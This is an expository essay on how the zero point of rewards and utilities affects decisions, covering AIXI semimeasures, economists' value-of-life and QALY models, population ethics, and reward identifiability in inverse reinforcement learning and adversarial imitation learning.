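Campbell argues for reading the missing probability literally, as the probability that the sequence stops. Suppose a black box has fallen to Earth and is stamping 0s and 1s on a tape. Nobody knows how it works, so a good predictor should consider three possibilities: the next symbol is a 0, it is a 1, or the box never stamps another. The missing probability is the probability of the third. Ray Solomonoff, who invented this approach to prediction, preferred to rescale the other two probabilities so that they sum to 1. Campbell objects that this makes the predictor unsuitable for a box that might stop.

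Sterkenburg finds readings of this kind hard to reconcile with the claim that any prediction problem can be encoded in 0s and 1s. If that claim is true, the end can be encoded too, for example as a string that means "finished". For an agent, this string would be a percept with a reward. The agent's designer would then have to choose the value of the end explicitly, instead of leaving it at the 0 implied by the mathematics.

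Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong arguments that the shortfall tends to coincide with a chance of death. In a forum post about the paper, *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth adds that the death interpretation has not been sufficiently justified. A program can stop making predictions when nothing dangerous is happening to the agent. A program that correctly predicts a robot's destruction might also represent it as a blank camera image and a reward of 0 at every later step, with no probability missing.

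Martin and colleagues study incomputable agents and caution that the agents people actually build may behave differently.

### The shortfall as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter instead interpret the missing probability as ignorance. Some programs stop making predictions, but the history continues, and the agent does not know how. A semimeasure then represents a set of ordinary probability distributions, called a credal set, which assign the missing probability in different ways. In Campbell's example, 0100 could have any probability from 0.3 to 0.5, with the rest of the 0.6 assigned to 0101.

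An agent with many probability distributions needs a rule for turning them into a single value. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, named after the French mathematician Gustave Choquet. For a utility function u that is never negative, it is

∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db,

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability the semimeasure gives to a utility of at least b. With ordinary probabilities, this formula yields the expected utility. With a semimeasure of this kind, it yields the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the credal set allows. In effect, the agent assumes that the missing probability goes to the worst possible continuation.

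Suppose that after 010 has appeared, a bet pays 6 if the next symbol is a 0 and 12 if it is a 1. The agent is sure of at least 6 and has a guaranteed 1/6 chance of 6 more, so the Choquet integral is 6 + 6 × 1/6 = 7. Assigning all the missing 1/3 probability to the symbol that pays less gives the same answer, since 6 × 5/6 + 12 × 1/6 is also 7. If the missing 1/3 were a chance of death with no payment, the bet would be worth 5.

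In the perilous environment the possible rewards are 1 and 2. If the predictions stop, the agent receives at worst a reward of 1 at every later step. The risky policy therefore guarantees 1 at every step, plus another 1 for as long as the predictions last, so it is worth 1 + 1/3 = 4/3. The safe policy is still worth 1. The agent now takes the risky action, even though its decision rule is pessimistic, because the worst case after action 2 is no worse than the reward from action 1.

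After we add c to every reward, the worst possible reward is 1 + c. The safe policy is worth 1 + c and the risky one 4/3 + c, so the choice is the same for every c. This holds generally, because every distribution in the credal set is over endless histories, which all have the same discounted lifetime.

The table compares the treatments. The last row uses Solomonoff's rescaling, under which action 2 never ends the interaction. All the values with c follow from the definitions above.

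| Treatment of the missing probability | Safe policy | Risky policy | Risky policy is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, with a reward of 0 | 1 + c | 2/3 + c/3 | when c is below −1/2 |
| Death, with a reward of c | 1 + c | 2/3 + c | never |
| Only endless histories count | 1 + c | 0 | when c is below −1 |
| Ignorance, with the worst continuation | 1 + c | 4/3 + c | always |
| Rescaled to sum to 1 | 1 + c | 2 + c | always |

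The death and ignorance readings agree in the usual setting for AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward, the Choquet integral equals the standard value. The worst continuation then gives a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death. If we count 0 as a possible reward in the perilous environment, although neither action ever gives it, the risky policy is worth 2/3 on both readings. The readings differ again if we add a constant c to every reward, because the lowest possible reward becomes c while the reward for death stays at 0.

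The Choquet reading therefore still assigns a value to the end of the predicted history, namely the lowest reward the agent considers possible. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the agent's preferences, but changing the list of possible rewards can. If the lowest reward on the list is m, the risky policy is worth 2/3 + 2m/3 before any shift, which is more than the safe policy's 1 whenever m is above 1/2. A designer could make this agent prefer the safe policy by adding a reward of 0 to the list, even if no action ever produced it.

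The ignorance reading has a computational advantage. If utilities are non-negative and a program can approximate them from below, it can also approximate the Choquet integral from below. A program cannot always do this for the standard value under the death reading when some rewards are negative, because those rewards can lower its estimate as it finds more ways for the agent to survive, whereas positive rewards can only raise it. Subtracting a constant from every reward can therefore make an agent's values harder to compute as well as change its choices.

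Wyeth and Hutter say that treating the shortfall as ignorance does not in itself justify assuming the worst, and that one might instead look for a philosophically justified way to rescale the probabilities, as Solomonoff did. They describe their analysis as exploratory, and Wyeth writes in the post that the conference paper doesn't include complete proofs and that its implications for rationality need further study.

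## How do economists set the zero for human lifetimes?

Economists who study how people trade money against the risk of death usually set the utility of death to 0 and estimate how far above 0 an ordinary year of life is. They need that estimate because a human life has a variable length. The utility of each year works like a reward, and death is the absorbing state.

If c is what a person consumes in a year, u(c) is the utility of living that year, S is the chance of being alive for it and γ is the discount factor, then

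lifetime utility = u(c₁) + γS₂u(c₂) + γ²S₃u(c₃) + …

Rosen (1988), in *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy*, explains why we may set the utility of death at 0. Suppose surviving is worth a(c), dying is worth M, and the chance of survival is p. Expected utility is then p·a(c) + (1 − p)M. Subtracting M from the utility of both states gives p[a(c) − M] and changes no choice, because both utilities shift by the same amount. The new utility of living, u(c) = a(c) − M, is the difference in utility between living and dying. We can't then add a constant to u alone, because that would raise the utility of living while leaving that of death at 0.

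### When the constant matters

Adding a constant to the utility of every year is like adding one to every reward. If people can't affect their chances of survival, it doesn't change their choices, including how much they save.

Suppose the utility of a year is b − 1/c, where c is consumption that year, and someone has 6 units of consumption to spread over this year and next, with a 25% chance of living to next year. There is no interest or discounting. The best plan is to consume 4 now and keep 2 for next year, which gives an expected utility of 1.25b − 0.375. Splitting the consumption evenly gives 1.25b − 0.417. The first plan is better by the same amount for any b.

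Now suppose a treatment that costs 2 would make survival certain. Buying it leaves 4 units, which are best split evenly, for a lifetime utility of 2b − 1. The treatment is worth buying only if b is above 5/6.

*Recursive Preferences, the Value of Life, and Household Finance* (Bommier, Harenberg and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways economists have treated the constant. Those who study saving generally ignore it because they take survival as given, but those who study what people pay for safety have to include it.

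To express the value of a year in units of consumption, we divide the year's utility by the rate at which extra consumption adds utility. If the year's utility is b − 1/c, that rate is 1/c², so the year is worth bc² − c. The table uses c = 2. Its last column gives the certain consumption that is as good as an even chance of consuming 1 or 4.

| b | Utility of a year | Value of a year in consumption | Certain equivalent of the gamble |
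|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −2 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6 | 1.6 |

All three people would take the same gambles over consumption and save in the same way, but they would pay different amounts for another year. When b is 0, every year is worse than death however much the person consumes, because −1/c is always negative. When b is 1, life is better than death if consumption is above 1.

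### Health spending and dangerous gambles

The constant also affects how spending on health changes as people get richer. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, begin with a simple model in which lifetime utility is life expectancy times the utility of a year. The best ratio of health spending to other consumption is then

(% gain in life expectancy from 1% more health spending) / (% gain in yearly utility from 1% more consumption).

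Suppose that 1% more health spending always lengthens life by 0.25%, and that yearly utility is 1 − 1/c, where c is consumption. At a consumption of 2, 1% more consumption raises yearly utility by 1%, so health spending should be 0.25 times consumption, or a fifth of total spending. At a consumption of 3, the gain in utility is only 0.5%, and health should take a third. At 5, it should take half. The share rises because extra consumption adds less to yearly utility as people get richer, while extra years of life don't lose value in this way.

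Many earlier studies left out the constant, so they had to use utility functions such as 2√c that are positive without one. With 2√c, 1% more consumption always raises utility by 0.5%, so in this example the best share of income to spend on health would be a third at every income.

People whose utility is near zero may choose to risk death so that they can consume more if they survive. Rosen considers people without earnings who pool their wealth, so that the survivors share what the dead leave behind. Suppose each person has 1.5 units and yearly utility is again 1 − 1/c. Each has a utility of 1/3 if they all live. If they all accept a 25% risk of death, the survivors consume 2 each and have a utility of 1/2, so expected utility is 0.75 × 1/2 = 0.375. They prefer the gamble even though each of them would rather live on 1.5 than die. If the constant b were 2 instead of 1, they would refuse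 the gamble, because its expected utility would be 1.125, compared with 1.33 from living on 1.5.

This happens when 1% more consumption raises yearly utility by more than 1%. The underlying difficulty is that death becomes preferable when consumption is low enough. Bommier and colleagues attribute this to the usual assumption that people are equally willing to shift consumption between years however much they consume. They say economists could avoid the difficulty by assuming instead that people become more willing to do so as their consumption approaches zero.

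### Estimating the constant from risks people accept

Because people rarely choose between life and certain death, economists estimate the value of a statistical life from a more common choice, accepting a slightly higher risk of death for money. If 1,000 people would each pay $2,000 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 1,000, they would together pay $2 million to prevent one expected death.

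The philosopher John Broome defends the proportionality behind this in *How to value a person's life*. Under expected utility theory, a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is 1/10,000 as bad as death. But the amount a person would pay to remove a risk is proportional to the risk only when the risk is small. If someone has one year to live, consumes 2 and gets utility 1 − 1/c from consumption c, they would pay about 0.002 to remove a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, which implies a statistical value of 2. To escape certain death, they would pay at most 1, because paying more would make living worse than dying.

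Rosen used his earlier study of extra pay in dangerous occupations, written with the economist Richard Thaler. Weekly wages were about $4 higher, in 1968 dollars, for each additional annual death per 1,000 workers. Over a 50-week working year, that is $200 per worker, or $200,000 per expected death among 1,000 workers ($630,000 in 1986 dollars).

The average worker in the study was about 42. At an interest rate of 8%, $1 a year for the rest of a 42-year-old man's life is worth $10.80 today, so dividing $630,000 by 10.8 gives a value of about $58,300 for a year of life. That is 2.8 times the average worker's earnings of $20,800, all of which Rosen assumed the worker consumed. This implies that 1% more consumption would raise yearly utility by 0.36%.

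We can use this to find the zero if we assume a utility function, such as b − 1/c, where c is yearly consumption. A year is then worth bc − 1 times its consumption, so bc is 3.8. Life stops being better than death when consumption falls to 1/3.8 of the worker's level, or about $5,500 a year. The answer depends heavily on the interest rate. With no interest, a year is worth $19,660 and the zero is about $10,700. At 12%, the figures are $81,820 and about $4,200.

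Rosen gives the $630,000 estimate a sampling error of 25% and notes that studies comparing industries instead of occupations had produced estimates up to five times as large, the largest of which would put the zero near $1,400. Workers who choose dangerous jobs may also demand less pay for taking risks than other people would. And since these workers earned far more than any of the thresholds, the location of the zero depends mostly on the assumed curve.

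Becker, Philipson and Soares (2005), in *The Quantity and Quality of Life and the Evolution of World Inequality*, applied this kind of estimate to whole countries. Their yearly utility was roughly 5c^0.2 − 16.2, with the constant chosen to fit American evidence on risk, which puts the zero at an income of about $353 a year. Their constant is negative, while b has to be positive, because 5c^0.2 is always above 0 and −1/c is always below it. The meaningful comparison is between the incomes at which the two functions cross 0.

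The Population Reference Bureau (PRB) reproduces Becker and colleagues' results for 96 countries. Between 1960 and 2000, average life expectancy rose from 49 to 67 years and average income from $2,983 to $7,236. Becker and colleagues valued the longer lives at another $1,627 of income a year. In the countries that had been in the poorer half in 1960, the gain was worth $1,456 a year, nearly half of their average income in 2000. In the richer half it was worth $2,076, or about 11% of income. Inequality between countries did not fall up to the 1990s when measured by income alone, but it did when measured by income and longevity together.

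That conclusion depends on a zero well below the incomes of poor countries. If utility were b − 1/c with a zero at $5,500, an average life in the poorer half would count as worse than death, since income there was $3,092 even in 2000. Hardly anyone would accept this, which is a good reason not to extend that curve from American workers to much poorer people.

Hall and Jones also used American evidence, but to work out how much the country should spend on health. In their main case, they chose b so that their full model gave a value of a statistical life of $3 million for people aged 35 to 39 in 2000. Published estimates ranged from about $2 million to $9 million.

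| Value of a statistical life | b | 
|---|---|
| $3 million | 26.00 |
| $4 million | 34.35 |
| $5 million | 42.70 |

Each extra million raises b by 8.35. The relation is linear because adding 1 to b always adds the same number of discounted years of utility. These values of b assume that the marginal utility of consumption falls in proportion to 1/c². If it falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/c^1.5, matching the same $3 million requires b to be 30.53.

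The choice of b greatly affects policy. Americans spent about 15% of their resources on health in 2000. If a statistical life is valued at $5 million, the best share for that year would have been 28%. Across the cases Hall and Jones tried, the best share for 2050 ranged from 23% to 45%. They cite evidence that the value of a statistical life has grown about twice as fast as income, as their main case predicts. But within the United States, individuals' health spending rises less than proportionally with income. Hall and Jones suspect that insurance hides the effect of income, and leave the question to later studies.

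### The zero-condition for health

Health economists often measure the benefit of treatments in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in perfect health counts as 1 and a year in worse health counts as less. In the standard model, living T years in health state Q and then dying has a utility of

U(Q, T) = V(Q) × T,

where V(Q) is the weight for that state. Ten years with a weight of 0.6 are worth 6 QALYs. A state worse than death has a negative weight, so more time in it is worse.

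One way to find the weight for a health state is to ask what chance p of perfect health, with immediate death otherwise, would be as good as living in that state for certain. If death is worth 0 and perfect health 1, the weight is p. Another way is to ask how many healthy years would be as good as ten years in the state. Hall and Jones use published weights of 0.94 for 20-year-olds, 0.73 for 65-year-olds and 0.62 for 85-year-olds. These weights are ratios of utilities, so they are meaningful only once the utility of death is set to zero.

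*The Zero-Condition* (Miyamoto, Wakker and colleagues, 1998) shows that the standard model needs only two assumptions beyond expected utility. The first is risk neutrality about length of life, meaning that in any fixed state of health, a gamble over years of life is as good as living its average number of years for certain. The second is the zero-condition, which says that all health states are equally good when they last for zero years.

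In the proof, risk neutrality makes utility a straight line in T for each health state, V(Q)T + A(Q), but the intercept A(Q) could differ between health states. For example, utility might be T in perfect health and 0.5T + 2 with an illness, so that zero years of illness would be better than zero years of health. The zero-condition forces the intercept to be the same for every health state, and subtracting it from every utility gives the QALY formula.

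Miyamoto and colleagues call violations of the zero-condition impossible. "Healthy for zero years" and "ill for zero years" describe the same thing, so no experiment could show that someone prefers one to the other. Similarly, the empty history gave all histories a common starting point in Bowling and colleagues' theorem.

Risk neutrality is easier to doubt, because most people discount later years or dislike gambling with their lives. Miyamoto and colleagues therefore also give a more general model, in which utility is V(Q) × W(T) and W need not be a straight line. This model replaces risk neutrality with a condition called standard gamble invariance. Under this condition, if a healthy person finds 8 years for certain as good as an even chance of 20 years or none, someone in any other state of health must too, unless that state is exactly as good as death.

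Some people's preferences don't fit even this general model. Miyamoto and colleagues describe a patient in an almost intolerable condition who wanted to live five more years to see a son graduate from high school. For such a patient, extra years are good up to a point and bad afterwards, while someone in better health might want as many as possible. In an earlier study, Miyamoto and S. A. Eraker found that some patients would give up part of a long life for better health but none of a short one. Both patterns satisfy the zero-condition but violate standard gamble invariance.

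The model as a whole is therefore less certain than the zero-condition. Someone might dread dying with dementia and count it as a fixed loss, however long the dementia lasts. This loss would disappear at exactly zero years, as the zero-condition requires, but utility would drop suddenly just above zero. Risk neutrality rules out this drop, even though a person could coherently have such preferences.

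A different objection, made in *Drop Dead* (2020) from the Office of Health Economics, is that theories of measurement and utility don't require "dead" to be 0. The convention has caused practical trouble because researchers have to find negative weights for states worse than death and haven't agreed on how low these can go. The paper also argues that QALY gains can be calculated without distinguishing states better than death from states worse than death.

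Whether the choice of zero matters depends on the treatment. An operation that improves health from 0.5 to 0.62 for ten years gains 1.2 QALYs, and adding 0.2 to every weight leaves this gain unchanged. A drug that gives two more years at a weight of 0.5 gains 1 QALY, which becomes 1.4 after the same addition, so the drug now ranks above the operation. A health service needs some zero for length of life to choose between these treatments, but not to compare two operations that don't change how long patients live.

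### Risk aversion and the value of death

In the models so far, one feature of the utility function controls people's attitudes both to gambles over consumption and to differences in consumption between years. With b − 1/c, people dislike both. The economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, and separately Philippe Weil, developed preferences in which these attitudes can differ. These preferences are called recursive because the value of life from this year onwards is calculated from this year's consumption and the value of life from next year onwards.

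These preferences measure the value V of a future in units of consumption, so that a constant consumption of 2 forever has a value of 2. A risky future is worth the same as some certain value C. If the degree of risk aversion is 2, π is the chance of survival and D is the value of death, then

1/C = π/V + (1 − π)/D.

Studies of saving usually leave out the last term, which makes the model easier to solve because doubling a person's wealth then doubles everything else. But 1/D is 0 only if D is infinite, as Bommier and colleagues point out, so these studies implicitly assume that death is better than any life. If V is 2, certain survival gives a C of 2, while a 50% chance of death raises C to 4. A chance of death also raises C at any other degree of risk aversion above 1.

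D can't be set to 0 either, because the last term would then be infinite and any chance of death would make the whole future worthless. A value such as D = 1 would work, and would give a C of 1.33 in the example, but it loses the convenient scaling.

Other economists have kept the scaling by assuming a degree of risk aversion below 1 and a value of 0 for death. If the degree is 1/2, for instance, C is π²V, so a 50% chance of death reduces a future worth 2 to 0.5. The trouble now comes from the attitude to time. Most studies find that people are fairly unwilling to shift consumption between years. With a typical figure for this, the value of life from this year onwards follows

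1/V = (1 − γ)/c + (γ/π²)(1/V′),

where V′ is its value from next year onwards if the person survives. With a discount factor of 0.96, γ/π² exceeds 1 once the yearly risk of death passes about 2%, as it does in old age. The terms for later and later years then grow instead of shrinking, 1/V becomes infinite, and life is worth 0 whatever the person consumes. The only escape is for consumption to rise extremely fast with age. Bommier and colleagues report that people in such models consume almost nothing when young and enormous amounts when very old.

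They discuss two published attempts to avoid this. One keeps the risk of death low at every age, so nobody really grows old. The other adds a measure of health that declines with age, but in that model better health makes people worse off. *A Comment on Two Recent Contributions on the Value of Life* adds that some solutions make consumption at a given age and survival to that age substitutes, so that a person has less use for money in a year when they are more likely to be alive.

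*Recursive Preferences and the Value of Life. Theory and Application to Epidemics* (2024), from Bommier's group in Zurich, generalises the criticism. Recursive preferences with the convenient scaling can handle uncertain lifespans only if risk aversion is below 1 and people are more willing to shift consumption between years than most studies suggest. In his slides for a talk, *Risk Aversion and Life-Cycle Savings*, LeGrand concludes that the scaling must be dropped.

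Bommier and colleagues instead use risk-sensitive preferences, which Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced in 1995. Death is worth 0, and a future with utility V if the person survives is worth

C = −(1/k) log[πe^(−kV) + 1 − π],

where a larger k means more risk aversion. If k is 1, V is 2 and π is 0.5, then C is about 0.57, compared with 1 for someone indifferent to this risk. Whenever V is positive, a better chance of survival makes the person better off. Unlike Epstein and Zin's preferences, these never favour an option that would turn out worse in every circumstance.

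With preferences of this kind, the constant in yearly utility affects saving even when people can't change their chances of survival. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of living to a second year, and k is 1. When deciding how much to save, they multiply the benefit of extra consumption in that year by

πe^(−kV) / [πe^(−kV) + 1 − π].

If the second year is exactly as good as death, this weight is 0.5. It falls to 0.27 if the year's utility is 1 and rises to 0.73 if it is −1. A risk-averse person cares most about improving the bad outcome. When life is better than death, the bad outcome is dying early, so it makes sense to consume more while young.

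This reverses several earlier findings about risk aversion. The older models implicitly treated death as the good outcome, so a long life was a misfortune to insure against. Bommier and colleagues find that, once life has a positive value, more risk-averse people save less, hold fewer stocks and buy fewer annuities, which pay an income for as long as the buyer lives. An annuity pays most to people who have already had the luck of a long life, whereas savings can go to heirs after an early death. Bommier and colleagues' model explains why so few people buy annuities and also matches how much wealth people hold.

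### Adding people instead of years

The same problem arises when a policy affects how many people will ever live. Adding a constant to everyone's lifetime utility changes no comparison between populations of the same size, but it adds more to the total of a larger population. In *Population Issues in Social Choice Theory, Welfare Economics, and Ethics* (2005), the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson assign a utility of 0 to a neutral life, one that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. They then subtract a critical level from each person's lifetime utility before adding the results. Ten people with a utility of 6 each total 60, and twenty people with a utility of 4 each total 80. With a critical level of 3, the totals become 30 and 20, so the smaller population is better. A positive critical level prevents a huge population of barely worthwhile lives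 from counting as better than a smaller, happy one. However, it also means that adding someone whose life is good but below the critical level makes things worse.

Broome's *Weighing Lives* (2004) calls the level at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse the neutral level for existence. Broome argues that there is only one such level, though its exact position may be vague. Many people feel that there is a wide range of neutral levels, and that adding a happy person is neither good nor bad. Broome objects that if adding a person with a utility of 5 and adding the same person with a utility of 6 were each exactly as good as adding nobody, the two additions would be equally good, although the second is plainly better. The neutral level for existence needn't match the level at which it is neutral for a living person to go on living. If the neutral level for existence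 is 3, forty years worth 0.05 each add up to a life worth 2. Each year was worth living for the person, but adding the whole life makes the world worse by 1.

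## What do an agent's actions reveal about its zero?

Economists use the risks that workers accept to estimate how far above zero a year of life is. Inverse reinforcement learning extends this idea to any agent by inferring rewards from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell suggested that this could help a machine learn a skill from an expert, or help scientists find out what reward a natural system is maximising.

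The observer has to assume something about how rewards lead to actions. Ng and Russell assumed that the agent's policy is optimal and worked out the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes a reward of 0 for everything, because every policy is then equally good.

The other common assumption is that the agent is noisily optimal. As in Pitis's model of choice, its probability of taking an action of value Q is proportional to exp(βQ), so it takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call one version of this approach the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning.

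*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that an expert who always takes the best action reveals only which action is best, while a noisy expert also reveals how much better it is. If β is 1 and the noisy expert chooses B over A 73% of the time, B must be worth about 1 more than A, since log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1.

### Why an endless life hides the zero

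Even perfect knowledge of a noisy agent's policy leaves a lot open. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents that live forever and discount the future. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s with probability π(a|s). We can pick any number V(s) as the value of each state, and exactly one reward function will produce both those values and that policy:

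r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ × (expected V of the next state).

Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards to find. The four probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, and the missing 10 are the values of the states.

An agent may choose an action because it brings reward immediately or because it leads to a good state, and we can't tell which from one agent's choices. We often can by comparing two agents that have the same rewards but differ in patience or environment. Cao and colleagues prove that if these differences are large enough, the two agents' policies determine every reward up to a single constant added to all of them. They add that finding this constant requires directly observing a reward or a value in at least one state.

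They reach a similar result for tasks of a fixed length T, provided the observer knows what the final state is worth and the agent's actions sufficiently vary how long it spends in each state. The observer still cannot determine the constant, because every policy has the same discounted lifetime.

### Choices between shorter and longer lives

The constant becomes visible when the agent can affect its lifetime. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) include terminal states, where the reward is 0 forever. They prove that a noisily optimal policy determines the rewards up to potential-based shaping, apart from changes that average out over the possible next states. Shaping could produce a constant shift only if every state had the same nonzero potential, but a terminal state's potential must be 0.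 So if the agent can reach a terminal state, a constant shift will generally show up in its behaviour. The observer already knows the value of a terminal state, which is the information Cao and colleagues found missing.

Suppose an observer knows that option A gives a reward of 3 in one step and option B gives 1 in each of four steps, but doesn't know how much the agent likes or dislikes being active. Call this amount c per step. Without discounting, A is again worth 3 + c and B is worth 4 + 4c, so if an optimal agent chooses B, c is at least −1/3. The choice sets no upper limit on c, because increasing c adds more to B's value than to A's.

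The observer can narrow the range by changing A's reward. If that reward is a, the agent is indifferent when c is (a − 4)/3. The table shows the choices of an agent whose c is 0.

| A pays | Choice | What the choice shows | Range so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | B | c is at least −0.33 | −0.33 and up |
| 6 | A | c is at most 0.67 | −0.33 to 0.67 |
| 4.5 | A | c is at most 0.17 | −0.33 to 0.17 |
| 3.75 | B | c is at least −0.08 | −0.08 to 0.17 |

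Each of the last two choices halves the range. Choosing the longer life sets a lower bound on c and choosing the shorter one sets an upper bound, so an agent that always picks the longest life never reveals an upper bound. In Russell and Norvig's grid, for example, an agent that takes the shortest route to the +1 exit, despite the risk of slipping, must have a living reward between −0.4278 and −0.0850. If the agent never leaves, we learn only that its living reward isn't negative.

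An observer can calculate c exactly from how often a noisy agent chooses B. The logarithm of the agent's odds of choosing B is β(4 + 3c − a). If β is 1, A's reward a is 3 and the agent chooses B 95% of the time, the log odds are 2.94 and c is about 0.65. An observer who doesn't know β can find it by raising a and measuring how much the log odds fall per unit of reward.

These calculations assume that the observer knows everything about the rewards except the constant. Without that knowledge, a preference for continuing can look the same as an aversion to ending. For example, a survival bonus of 1 per step and a penalty of 100 for falling produce the same behaviour in a walking robot when γ is 0.99, because the two reward functions differ only by potential-based shaping.

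Watching a second agent with the same rewards but a lower discount factor also helps here. With γ = 0.9, missing out on the bonus of 1 per step makes a fall as bad as losing 10, while the penalty for falling is still 100. If this second robot gives up a reward of 20 to avoid a fall, the bonus can't explain why.

In recent work, researchers accept that some ambiguity will remain. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result about shaping to continuous states and actions, again with a potential of 0 after the last step. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) argues that a shaped version of the true rewards is enough for a learner that only has to imitate the expert in the same task.

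### Agents whose preferences change over time

The results so far assume that each further step of delay multiplies a reward by the same γ. Behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically instead, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the consequences with the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym.

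Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30. Going home has a reward of 0 and ends the episode. If k is 1, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than going home. But once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is now better.

Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways an agent can deal with this. A resolute agent sticks to its original plan and exercises. A naïve agent joins expecting to exercise, then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home and doesn't join.

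The inferred zero can depend on whether the observer assumes the agent is naïve, resolute or sophisticated. Suppose we add c to the reward for every step. Once the agent is at the gym, exercising is at least as good as going home only when −1 + 1.5c is at least c, so c must be at least 2. At the outset, joining and exercising is at least as good as going home when 1 + 1.83c is at least c, so c need only be at least −1.2. If we see someone join and exercise, c is at least −1.2 if they are resolute, but at least 2 if they are naïve or sophisticated. Someone who joins and then goes home must be naïve, with c between −1.2 and 2.

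Skalse and Abate also study noisy versions of these agents in tasks where every life ends within a limited number of steps. They prove that in nearly all such tasks, an agent's behaviour doesn't determine what it would do with a different discount function, if the two functions discount the first step of delay differently. For any true reward function, there is another that leads to the same behaviour under the first discount function but different behaviour under the second. So even if we could observe a person who discounts hyperbolically without limit, we might not be able to work out what would be best for them under a fixed γ. They suggest studying what happens when the observer assumes the wrong discount function, and point to their 2023 and 2024 papers on such mistaken assumptions.

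### Using inferred rewards in a new task

Cao and colleagues want to find an agent's actual rewards so that they can predict what it will do when its circumstances change. An unknown constant in those rewards is harmless if the new task is also endless or has a fixed length, but it can determine what the agent does if the new task lets the agent stop.

Suppose a warehouse robot works around the clock. It earns 2 for each step it carries a box and −1 for each step it waits, so it carries boxes whenever there are any. Its behaviour shows at most that carrying is worth 3 more than waiting. We then give the inferred rewards to a new robot that can switch itself off, after which it gets 0 forever.

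| Inferred rewards for carrying and waiting | While there are boxes | When no more boxes will come |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and −1 | Carries them | Switches off |
| 5 and 2 | Carries them | Waits forever |
| −1 and −4 | Switches off | Switches off |

All three pairs explain the first robot's behaviour equally well. The pair an algorithm returns depends on something other than the data, such as its initial estimates.

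Skalse and colleagues show that a new task can cause even worse problems if rewards may depend on the next state. Suppose an action leads through the left or right door with equal probability, and its true reward is 0 either way. A reward of 10 for the left door and −10 for the right has the same average, so it produces the same behaviour. But if the action always leads left in the new task, it will seem to be worth 10. They prove that wherever the new task changes what an action leads to, such as by adding a chance of termination, the inferred reward for that action could be any number.

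### A classifier as the source of reward

In adversarial imitation learning, a program trains a classifier to estimate the probability, D, that a step came from an expert rather than the agent, and rewards the agent for steps that look like the expert's. The program retrains the classifier as the agent improves. If the agent imitates the expert perfectly, the classifier can't distinguish their steps, and D is 0.5.

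Researchers have used several formulas to turn D into a reward. The first two below are variants of GAIL, and the third belongs to a related method, AIRL.

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

Under all three formulas, a more convincing step gets a higher reward. But Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the first formula is always positive and the second always negative, while the time after an episode ends implicitly has a value of 0. The first formula therefore favours survival even when the expert was trying to finish quickly, and the second favours ending the episode even when the expert was trying to survive.

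They give an example with three places. The expert goes from the first to the second and then to the goal, where the episode ends. The agent goes back from the second place to the first once before finishing. A fully trained classifier gives the step from the first place to the second a D of 0.5, the step to the goal 2/3 and the step back 0. With the positive formula and γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78. The agent earns nothing for the step back, but it repeats the first step and its total is 2.44, so it has no reason to give up the detour.

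The negative formula can make a perfect imitation score worse than an immediate failure. Suppose the expert is a robot that walks forever. An agent that walks exactly the same way gets −0.69 per step, which adds up to −69 with γ = 0.99. If it falls on its first step and the classifier gives that step a D of 0.01, it gets a total of −4.6.

AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, and perfect imitation earns 0 per step, the same as after the episode ends. Early in training, the classifier easily distinguishes the agent's steps from the expert's, so most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents then commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

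To test the effect of the reward's sign alone, they used a classifier that had learned nothing and always output 0.5. The positive formula then gives a reward of 0.69 at every step, whatever the agent does. An agent trained on this constant reward scored around 1,000 with Hopper, the one-legged robot, about a third of the expert's score. Although it was trained without expert data, it did better than behavioural cloning, which directly copies the expert's actions.

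The same positive formula was also tested on two simulated tasks in which finishing sooner was better. In one, a robot arm had to reach one of three blocks as quickly as possible, and in the other it had to push one block next to another. People wearing virtual-reality headsets provided 600 demonstrations, but the agent completely failed to learn from them.

Kostrikov and colleagues' solution is to let the classifier judge the absorbing state as well. They add absorbing steps to the expert's and the agent's recordings, with a marker that identifies them, and the classifier learns whether having ended is typical of the expert. The last step's return becomes

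r(last step) + γ r(absorbing state)/(1 − γ).

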